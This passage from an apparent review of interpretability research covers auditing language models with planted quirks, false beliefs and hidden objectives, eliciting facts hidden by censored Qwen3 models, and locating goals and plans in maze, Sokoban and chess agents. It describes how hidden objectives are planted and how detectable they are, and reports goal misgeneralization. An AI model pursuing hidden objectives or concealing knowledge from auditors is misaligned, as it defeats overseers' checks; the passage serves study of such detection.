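These averages often revealed the subject of the planted training, though they should reveal very little if planting changed a model only where the flaw was relevant. For a model trained to love cats, the tokens that best matched the difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model with false beliefs about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about cake. An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as an agent that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

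Minder and colleagues suspect this is a kind of overfitting, in which the planted examples all share a theme and the model learns a slight bias toward that theme on all inputs. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the flaw harder to plant.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a more natural flaw is harder to find. The researchers planted the same harmless quirks in several ways, including false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. They adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk showed up about equally often. In the most realistic version, they worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, and those models were usually among the hardest to interpret.

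Quirks were even harder to find in models that had picked them up by imitating another model's answers. The researchers tested these models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained on the quirk directly. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that Minder and colleagues recommended, was unreliable. In eight comparisons, it made the oracles much less accurate in two, made them much more accurate in two, and changed little in the other four. All of these models had only about a billion parameters, but the results are a serious problem for any benchmark that plants its flaws in only one way, because planting them differently could have reversed its ranking of methods.

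Careless planting can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many planted models had lost some of their general ability. Some repeated themselves in ordinary conversation, and others could no longer explain a decision. The researchers then used the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Across 19 of the quirky models, the lens showed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues suggest moving a planted model part of the way back to the original by averaging their weights:

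W = (1 − q) × W before planting + q × W after planting

At q = 1 the model keeps the full flaw and all the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. The hope is that some value in between keeps most of the flaw and little of the damage.

### A flaw the researchers did not plant

The nearest thing to a comparison between planted and unplanted flaws comes from Chinese language models that censor political subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often answered falsely but sometimes told the truth, so they evidently knew the facts. The researchers knew the right answers because these were facts about the world, and they collected more than 1,500 such facts from an uncensored model.

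Some methods that had worked on planted models failed here. Having the model write the user's message, a trick from the hidden-objective game, made it less honest than simply asking it did. The researchers also found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped. One of the best methods was much simpler. They presented the question as part of a document comparing a censored "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI", and let the model continue the document. Probes carried over fairly well, although their training examples had nothing to do with censorship. Each pair of examples contained the same answer, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate.

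This is a warning against trusting results from planted models alone, but it isn't a clean comparison. The censorship is presumably deliberate too, but its designers weren't trying to build a test for auditors, and hiding facts about history is quite different from hiding an objective. A better experiment would plant the same censorship in an uncensored model, then try the same methods on that model and the originally censored one.

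### Knowing the flaw but not the mechanism

Even when a planted flaw is perfectly realistic, researchers know only what they trained the model to do, not which internal computations make it do so. *Pando* (2026) is unusually clear about this limit. Its language models learn a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The rule is a small decision tree that depends on up to four facts, so researchers can check exactly which facts should matter. But the study does not claim that the models store the rule as a tree, so an auditor who recovers the rule has explained the behaviour correctly but may still know nothing about the mechanism.

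The hidden-objective game has the same gap. A team won by naming the objective. It could do that by reading the training data, without finding where the model represents the objective or how that representation changes an answer. Naming the objective may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model is safe to release, but it would not show whether anyone can find a learned goal or a plan inside a network.

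Small agents still have an advantage here, because the experimenter can compute the correct plan at every step. In a maze, a short program can label the cheese 0, the squares next to it 1, the squares next to those 2, and so on. From any square, the best move is to a neighbour with a lower number. The experimenter can do the same for a rival goal, such as one corner of the maze, and then choose mazes in which the two goals require different moves. If she believes that some activations represent the agent's next five moves, she can compare the moves she reads from them with the five best ones, thousands of times.

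Nobody can do this for the model trained to please reward models. When asked to explain photosynthesis, it may finish by recommending a documentary. It may already be planning that recommendation at the fortieth word, or it may start only at the end, and the planted objective is consistent with both. *Pando* supplies a right answer for every input, but the answer is a single word, so there is no sequence of actions to plan.

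The agent's plan may differ from the correct one, however. An agent that follows a rule of thumb, such as "keep heading up and right", could make the best move in most mazes without representing a route. The experimenter can exclude this explanation by building a maze where the rule fails, but only if she has thought of the rule.

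## Can a learned goal be found? The maze agent

When Langosco and colleagues trained the 3.5-million-parameter maze network, they always started the agent at the bottom left and put the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. An agent that had learned to get cheese would have behaved much like one that had learned to head for the corner. The difference appeared when the experimenters put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The agent sometimes fetched it, and sometimes ignored it and carried on towards the corner.

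Mini and colleagues chose this network in 2023 because of that failure, and because anyone can see where an agent in a maze is heading. They wanted to find the agent's goals in the network's activations. The network has no memory, so anything it represents about its target has to come from the current image of the maze.

### Cheese or corner

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent's route can't be used to tell which one it is seeking. The informative mazes have a decision square, a junction where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training corner. Someone who always predicted that the agent would get the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time.

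To do better, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three distances predicted the agent's choice fairly reliably:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to get the cheese when any of these was longer. Together they correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes that the researchers had not used for fitting.

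The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. In one maze, the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese that was farther from the corner.

The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is more surprising, because an agent that only minimized the time to its reward would respond to the number of steps and ignore how close the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues concluded that the sight of nearby cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin, because the two distances from the decision square are closely correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 networks trained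 with corner blocks of different sizes, the effect of straight-line distance disappeared or reversed in four of them.

They describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context. "Go to the corner" can't fully describe its behavior even in training, since an agent that went to the block and stopped would usually miss the cheese. In some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, but settles in a dead end well below the corner.

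### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in all. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The positive patch moved with the cheese. The team picked out by eye ten more channels that followed the cheese.

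To test whether the eleven channels affect the agent's behavior, the team ran the agent on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from a second maze. If the channels affect behavior only by carrying the cheese's location, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if all the walls are different. If the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the agent should act as if the cheese were at that location in the original maze.

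Across 200 mazes, swapping in channels from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases. Swapping in channels from a maze with cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The 40% is stronger support for the hypothesis than it appears, because a new location often calls for the same move as the old one, and the agent ignores some cheese anyway. The 11% counts against the hypothesis. It should be close to zero if the channels carry only the cheese's location, so they evidently carry other information that affects behaviour.

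The result was weaker when the team averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the cheese's location makes a difference only for the eleven, but the difference is small. An average like this hides large changes at a few important junctions because it also includes many squares where nothing happens. This may be why the decision-square test gave a clearer result.

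### Moving the target with one activation

If the eleven channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, a researcher should be able to redirect the agent by writing a false location into them. Mini and colleagues chose a square, found the matching point in channel 55's grid, and set that one activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5 at every step, without retraining the network. The agent often walked to the chosen square instead of the real cheese.

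However, channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese, so the edit was about nine times stronger than anything the cheese itself produces. The team had tuned the edit's strength by hand on a single maze.

To measure success, they used the probability of each correct move along the shortest path to the target. For a path of t steps with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the score is

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

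The score is a kind of average over the steps, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, it averaged 0.647 over all possible targets. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695.

Neither figure is a success rate. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a 20-step path without a wrong move only about once in 6,000 attempts, though it might still reach the target after some wrong moves. One researcher's offhand estimate comes closest to a success rate. For the largest mazes, with edits to about eleven activations, it was 50% for targets at the top left and 14% for targets at the bottom right.

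That gap reflects the method's main limit. The agent is easy to redirect to squares near its usual route from the bottom left to the top right, but gets harder to redirect as the target gets farther from that route. When the team edited seven of the channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. The edit still made the agent more likely to go to those distant squares.

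Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. Hilton's team had reached the same conclusion about buzzsaws in CoinRun.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team's other method was to build steering vectors from pairs of mazes. For the cheese vector, they ran the network twice with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

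v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

Here h is the list of all 32,768 activations in the middle layer. The researchers then subtracted v from the activations at every step of the agent's walk. Suppose the layer had only two activations, with values (0.9, 0.4) when the cheese is present and (0.2, 0.5) when it is absent. The cheese vector v is then (0.7, −0.1). If the activations at a later square are (1.0, 0.3), subtracting v changes them to (0.3, 0.4), and the rest of the network uses these new values.

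The subtraction has to work at the starting square, because it produces exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. It isn't guaranteed to work at other squares, but across 100 mazes it reduced the median probability that the agent turned towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding a random vector of similar size made the agent's moves incoherent, so the effect isn't just the result of disturbing the network.

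Two further results suggest that subtracting the vector did not remove the agent's desire for cheese. Adding the vector did not strengthen the agent's attraction to cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. A general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Grietzer's explanation was that subtracting the vector stops the agent from seeing cheese at one location, while adding it signals the presence of cheese that the agent can already see. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as taking the cheese away, though in a few it did not.

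Alex Turner, who supervised the project, then looked for a second vector. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was drawn more strongly to the top right when a path led all the way into the corner. Turner edited a maze to open such a path and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. He gave the idea a 30% chance of working on the first attempt, and it worked. Adding this top-right vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The team published this result as a plot, without giving an average.

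Subtracting the top-right vector did nothing, and Turner could not explain why. In small mazes, adding it often did nothing either. In one large maze, adding 20 times the vector made the agent tend to move down and left. At ordinary strength, however, adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Langosco and colleagues had trained other networks, and the cheese vector also worked on all of those that ever made a detour for cheese. These results encouraged Turner to try the same arithmetic on language models.

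Mini and colleagues suggest that the top-right vector raises the priority the agent gives to the corner. It could instead make the network register an open path that isn't there, as the cheese vector seems to do. The vector transfers between mazes, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the top-right corner is in the same part of the picture in every full-sized maze. One of Turner's results favours the second explanation, because a vector made from a tiny maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one. The software pads small mazes with walls and centres them in the picture, so the tiny maze's top-right corner was near the middle. The vector therefore seems to have encoded a place in the picture rather than the idea of a corner.

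### Belief or desire?

When Mini and colleagues first posted their results online, they called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why it wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is. A false belief can change where someone goes without changing what she wants, as when a person who wants coffee walks to the wrong café because someone gave her the wrong address.

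The researchers gave two answers. First, they used "motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that moves with the cheese, when the maze contains any. On this definition, changing the agent's estimate of the cheese's location changes its motivation. They added that any motivation will look like plain mechanism once someone has analysed it. Second, they said the channels seem to feed different computations, each of which encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, seemed to affect behaviour only in certain parts of the maze.

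The commenter accepted that motivation must be made of simple parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent with complicated plans. Such an agent might also have values, which would be separate components and better ones to edit. The researcher who replied agreed about control, and said the aim was more to learn how training builds motivations.

The objection is largely right about channel 55. The first answer avoids the problem only by definition, and the second depends on how the rest of the network uses the channels, which the team said it did not yet understand. The team's results also fit a belief better than a goal. The agent sometimes ignores the edited location, as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it ignores both more often when they are far from its usual route. An agent would treat a false report of cheese this way, but it should not so readily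 ignore an instruction to go somewhere.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) also studied this network, but closer to its final decision. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, which changes the first move towards the cheese from up to right. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was strongly active when the way to the cheese was up, and channel 73 was strongly active when it was right. The study then examined decision squares where channel 73 was strongly active. When the cheese was in the training corner, right led to it 98% of the time. When the cheese was elsewhere, right led to it only 33% of the time and led to the corner in the other cases. The agent went right 98% of the time in both sets of mazes.

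Channels in the middle of the network track the cheese wherever it is, while channels near the end often point to the corner instead. The agent's mistake must arise between them, and neither study explains how.

Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel pushes the agent upwards. The result is weaker evidence about goals, because the cheese was at the bottom right in all 1,000 test mazes, so almost anything that discouraged upward moves would have helped.

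To separate belief from desire, researchers would need an agent that doesn't always want the cheese. They could train one in mazes with coloured borders, where reaching the cheese earns a reward if the border is blue and a penalty if it is orange. They would then write a false cheese location into the channels that track the cheese. If those channels hold a belief, the agent should approach the false location when the border is blue and avoid it when the border is orange. If they instead hold an instruction to go to that location, the agent should approach it in both cases. The researchers could also look for an edit that makes the agent avoid cheese inside a blue border while a probe still reads the cheese's location correctly, which would be much better evidence of a desire.

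Desires are easier to measure from behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different goal. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They gave every object a score, s, and modelled the agent's choice as

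P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Training did not require choices to follow this pattern, but scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the others. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, so two agents with the same final task could pursue different goals.

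An interpretability researcher who edits an agent to desire one object more should expect that object's score to rise relative to all the others, wherever the objects are. Such scores alone can't separate belief from desire, because an agent that hardly noticed black objects would also give them low scores, however much it would have liked to reach them.

### An agent with several targets

The original maze has only one object to pursue. A master's student at the University of Cape Town extended the work to Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze and CoinRun. The player collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks that block its way to a gem. The student trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and with a key or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone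 straight to the gem, but in 93% of trials it took the blue key first.

The same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, though the student had expected separate channels for each object, like the eleven that follow the cheese. When the student ran the agent down the same corridor four times, with a different object at the end each time, the activations rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

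If strength indicates the target, then adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change the target, and it did.

| Layer changed | Number added | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | None | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.3 | Red key in 75% |

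The agent could still find its way around the maze. But the student had to try many numbers to learn which one led to which object, and so controlled the agent without understanding it well.

The student proposes an explanation called spatial gating. In some channels, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. Each time the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore makes its activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. It is unclear why adding a negative number should lead the agent to the red key.

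A more direct test supports the idea. The student set the activations to zero over three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. The picture of the maze had not changed, and zero is within the normal range of these activations, unlike the +5.5 in channel 55. The agent still avoided the zeroed regions when the student shuffled the objects among the arms. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect.

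The student describes the negative activations as both marking places worth visiting and suppressing later objectives, two roles that don't fit together well. If negative values suppressed a region, setting them to zero should make the agent more willing to go there, but it stayed away. The experiment fits better with the idea that negative values mark places the agent still has to visit.

Such a marker is closer to a goal than anything in channel 55, because it concerns where the agent still has to go and not just where things are. But the commenter's objection can be adapted to it, since the edits may change the agent's belief about how much of the game it has completed, and the agent then does what it always does at that stage. The student also worked mostly with one saved copy of one network, and found that the details of individual channels shifted as training continued.

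### What counts as finding a goal

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a stricter search, for a component that holds the agent's current goal and that a researcher could overwrite with a different one. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards many achievements, most of which depend on earlier ones. Probes on the agent's activations predicted well which item it would gather or craft next. But probes on the raw description of the game's state did equally well, because the next sensible step is usually obvious from the situation. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not change what the agent pursued.

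Editing the agent's weights worked better. The experimenters trained a copy of the agent further with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. Weights for two different rewards also mostly worked together. The experimenters cautiously interpret this as strengthening reflexes tied to particular rewards. Because the new weights came from training on the new reward, the experiment locates what that training changed. The original agent may never have had a goal of killing cows.

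In these studies, "finding a goal" has meant finding the agent's representation of where its target is or which places it still has to visit, or finding which weights to replace to change what it does. The maze study partly meets the standard of sending the agent to a different target as predicted, since its intervention works well near the agent's usual route but poorly elsewhere. None of the studies has separated an agent's goal from its representation of its surroundings.

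The maze agent may have had no representation of its goal to isolate. An agent that always pursues the same thing does not need one, because training can build the pursuit into the weights, as a thermostat's wiring makes it respond to cold without storing the aim of a warm room. An agent whose task changed between episodes would be a better place to look, because it would have to keep track of its current task in its activations.

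## Can learned planning be found? Sokoban and chess agents

A plan has to change with the board, unlike a fixed goal. If an agent plans, its activations must therefore contain the plan while it acts, which gives researchers something definite to look for. They have searched most intensively in agents that play Sokoban and in a network that plays chess.

### A puzzle that punishes haste

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. One careless push can therefore make a level impossible to finish, whereas an agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze can walk back. An agent that pushes the nearest box to the nearest target may block the only route for another box and lose the level.

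The levels in these studies have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area. An agent usually loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, and gains 10 for finishing. A hasty push that forfeits the final reward therefore loses the agent as much as 100 wasted steps would.

Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means that the network has no built-in model of what its moves do and no built-in planning procedure. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has a 32-channel memory, laid out like the board, that persists between passes and between moves, so the agent could keep a half-finished plan as it moves.

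Guez and colleagues argued from the network's behavior that it plans. As expected of a planner, it handles unfamiliar layouts, needs relatively little training data, and solves more levels when given extra computation before it moves. The experimenters provide this computation by feeding it the opening position several times and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%.

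This suggests planning, but extra passes could help for a simpler reason. The network's filters each cover a three-by-three block of squares, so information moves only one square at a time, and a few more passes might just give it time to cross the board.

### What would count as search

A network that only recognizes patterns chooses a move directly from features of the current position. It might have learned never to push a box into a corner, or that a knight attacking a king and a queen at once usually wins the queen. Unlike a network that plans, it doesn't have to represent any later move.

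Search requires more than learned planning. The network must produce at least two candidate courses of action, predict something about where each leads, and choose between them on that basis. Taufeeque and colleagues use nearly the same definition in their 2024 study. The definition suggests a causal test. If researchers change only the later consequences of the candidate the network would have chosen, so that it turns out badly, the network should switch to another.

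Recognition can be mistaken for planning. A strong chess player may see a three-move checkmate all at once because she has seen it many times before. She represents the future moves and acts on them without comparing alternatives. A network trained on millions of positions could do the same. The best evidence against this explanation would be a plan that the network builds step by step, using rules that work anywhere on the board, including on boards unlike those in training.

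### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Bush and colleagues trained a network of the kind Guez and colleagues had introduced and tested it for each condition.

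For the first condition, the researchers used two probes on every square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never. It read only the square's 32 activations in one layer, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 parameters and could not have worked out much by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

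The evidence for the second condition is weaker because it consists mostly of examples. In one, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In others, the network reassigned a box to a different target. Routes seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. Five thinking steps also made the decoded plans more accurate on average over 1,000 levels, as one would expect if the network were improving them.

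To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, in which each level had a short route and a long one. In one set the agent walked the route itself, and in the other it pushed a box along it. The agent normally chooses the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

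| Layer changed | Agent walked the long way | Same, random vectors | Box went the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly well in some cases, and their results varied widely from run to run, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. But the probe's vectors worked much better, which shows that the agent uses these activations to choose its route, at least in simple levels with one choice to make. The experiment doesn't show how the agent comes to prefer one route to another, since marking a route "never" may work in the same way as putting a wall across it.

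Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million training steps. The agent started to benefit from thinking steps when the probes began to work well. This makes it less likely that the plans are a by-product with no role in the agent's skill.

### Fifty steps ahead, and pacing

Handmade levels are easier than ordinary ones, so Taufeeque and colleagues, working at the same time, tested their copy of the network on hard levels from a standard collection. Their copy has 1.29 million parameters, about a third as many as the maze agent. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

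They then edited the activations to change the direction the probe predicted for a box. The agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when an edit counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. Edits to the agent's own planned steps succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count.

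Except for the 82.5%, these rates are lower than those of Bush and colleagues, probably because the levels were harder and the edits affected only one square. The rest of the network's memory still contained the old plan. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan and followed it. Because the network keeps repairing its plan, the plan is hard to overwrite, and single edits don't reliably control the agent.

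The same study explained an odd habit. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box and ends up where it started. Every step costs 0.1, so training should have removed this habit if it were useless. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that pacing gives the network extra passes in which to finish its plan before an irreversible push. They had several kinds of evidence:

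- Most circles began in the first five steps. At that point the decoded plan was worse than at the same point in other levels, with an accuracy score of about 51% against 68%.
- The score improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and 0.60 otherwise.
- Six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

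They also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. It stood still more often as that penalty shrank, while the total time it spent circling or standing still hardly changed. Some circles are probably accidents, but together these results are convincing. They also explain why thinking steps help. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

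Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the network has a plan, but they doubted that it searches. They found no activations that represented the value of a plan, and the benefit of thinking time didn't track how much work a standard search program did on the same level. They had low confidence in this conclusion, and their caution was justified, since a later study found competing routes in the same network.

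### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, mostly worked without probes. They looked at all 96 memory channels and found that many, which they called path channels, represent the plan directly. For example, one channel is active at the squares from which a box will go down, and another at the squares from which a box will go right.

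A small invented board shows how the network fills them in. A box is at the top left of an open area three squares wide, and its target is at the bottom right. The agent has enough room outside the area to get behind the box. Two routes are equally short. Each arrow below stands for a positive activation in the channel for that direction.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Box ↓ → | → | ↓ |
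| **Middle** | ↓ | | ↓ |
| **Bottom** | → | → | Target |

The routes start at both the box and the target. Filters that respond to boxes activate the down and right channels at the box's square. Filters that respond to targets activate the squares from which one push would put a box on the target, so a right arrow appears at the bottom middle and a down arrow above the target.

Other filters, the plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments. In the down channel, an activation at the top left produces one in the square below, which is where the push would take the box. The filter therefore encodes a small part of what a move does, although nobody gave the network a model of the game. Similar filters work backward from the target. Weaker ones pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Because they are weaker, routes tend to go straight where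 they can. After a few passes the fragments meet, and negative contributions at the target stop the route from running past it.

At this point the box's square has two arrows, but the agent can push the box only one way. The channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, while each reinforces itself. A simplified version with invented numbers is

new down = 1.2 × down − 0.5 × right

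new right = 1.2 × right − 0.5 × down

If down starts at 0.6 and right at 0.5, they fall to 0.47 and 0.30 after one round and to about 0.41 and 0.13 after two. In the third round right falls below zero, leaving only down positive. In the real network, down reinforces itself slightly more than right does, which breaks the tie between equally good routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two channels on a board like this one, both routes stayed active.

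The network must also turn the plan for the box into a move for the agent. Channels for the agent's movements copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent must, for example, stand above a box to push it down. Another group of channels picks out the planned direction at the agent's current square, and the final layers turn it into a move.

Now suppose there is a wall at the bottom left. The downward route runs into it, and the network puts a negative activation there. The filters that extend a route carry negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value travels back up the left-hand column and weakens the downward arrow at the box. The network then plans the route to the right instead. The researchers call this backtracking. They tested it on a larger board by forcing the negative values at a wall to be positive, and the network's planned route then went through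 the wall.

They repeated this test on cases, taken from 512 levels, in which a planned step had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Forcing the value to be positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant pushes, but in only 48.9% in channels for pushes within about the next ten steps. These channels also use negative values to settle conflicts between directions, which probably explains the lower figure.

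### How much of the network this explains

The path-channel study explains how the network plans single routes very well, but it explains the whole network much less well. The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. To test the labels, they erased the state that chosen channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Part of this gap arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

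Editing the path channels for box movements changed the agent's action as intended 86.3% of the time. Editing the channels for the agent's own steps worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The probes had given weight to some channels that only correlated with the plan, which made them less effective for changing it.

The labels describe the activations only roughly, and 21 channels have no label. When Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the board's contents and the agent's later moves, the correlation averaged 66.4% for box-movement channels and 50.8% for agent-movement channels. These figures are lower limits, because the method could not represent routes that the network evaluated but did not take.

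Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. To save steps, the agent may push one box part of the way, move another, and return to the first, but nobody knows how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan for no apparent reason. None of the figures measures how much of the network's behaviour has been explained. To measure that, someone would have to write a planner from the description alone and check how often its moves match the network's.

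The explanation did lead to a successful repair, however. The network, which was trained on small boards, fails on zigzag corridors in boards larger than 15 by 15 because activation in its path channels fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. A network that had only memorized whole routes should not improve this way. Four other networks, trained separately, also developed path channels and extension filters.

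By the standard above, the network does search when there is a single box. It develops competing routes, obstacles weaken the ones that don't work, and the strongest remaining route determines the push. But it compares routes crudely. In one test, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one because that route's activation arrived more strongly. The network normally prefers short routes only because they tend to connect first. The step penalty used in training does not appear in the path channels.

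Taufeeque, Tucker and their co-authors go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues used for a trained network that searches for ways to score well on an objective it represents. They regard the strength of the path channels as a learned value function. This reading is reasonable but generous, because the activations mostly indicate whether a route connects and give little information about how good it is. Researchers can identify a search procedure in the network's weights, but it is less clear that they could identify a separate objective.

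### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs such as AlphaZero combine a neural network with an ordinary search program that tries out sequences of moves. To study learned planning, researchers have to remove the search program and examine the network alone. McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind probed AlphaZero for concepts that describe the present position, such as king safety and threats, but did not test for look-ahead.

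In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did test for look-ahead, using the network from Leela Chess Zero. The network has 109 million parameters, which makes it larger than the small agents discussed so far and about the size of GPT-2 Small. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Even without the search program, it has a very strong rating of above 2600 on the website Lichess.

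The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of play. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's second turn. They discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve, because those might not need look-ahead, and puzzles that Leela got wrong, because the researchers would not have known which line to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

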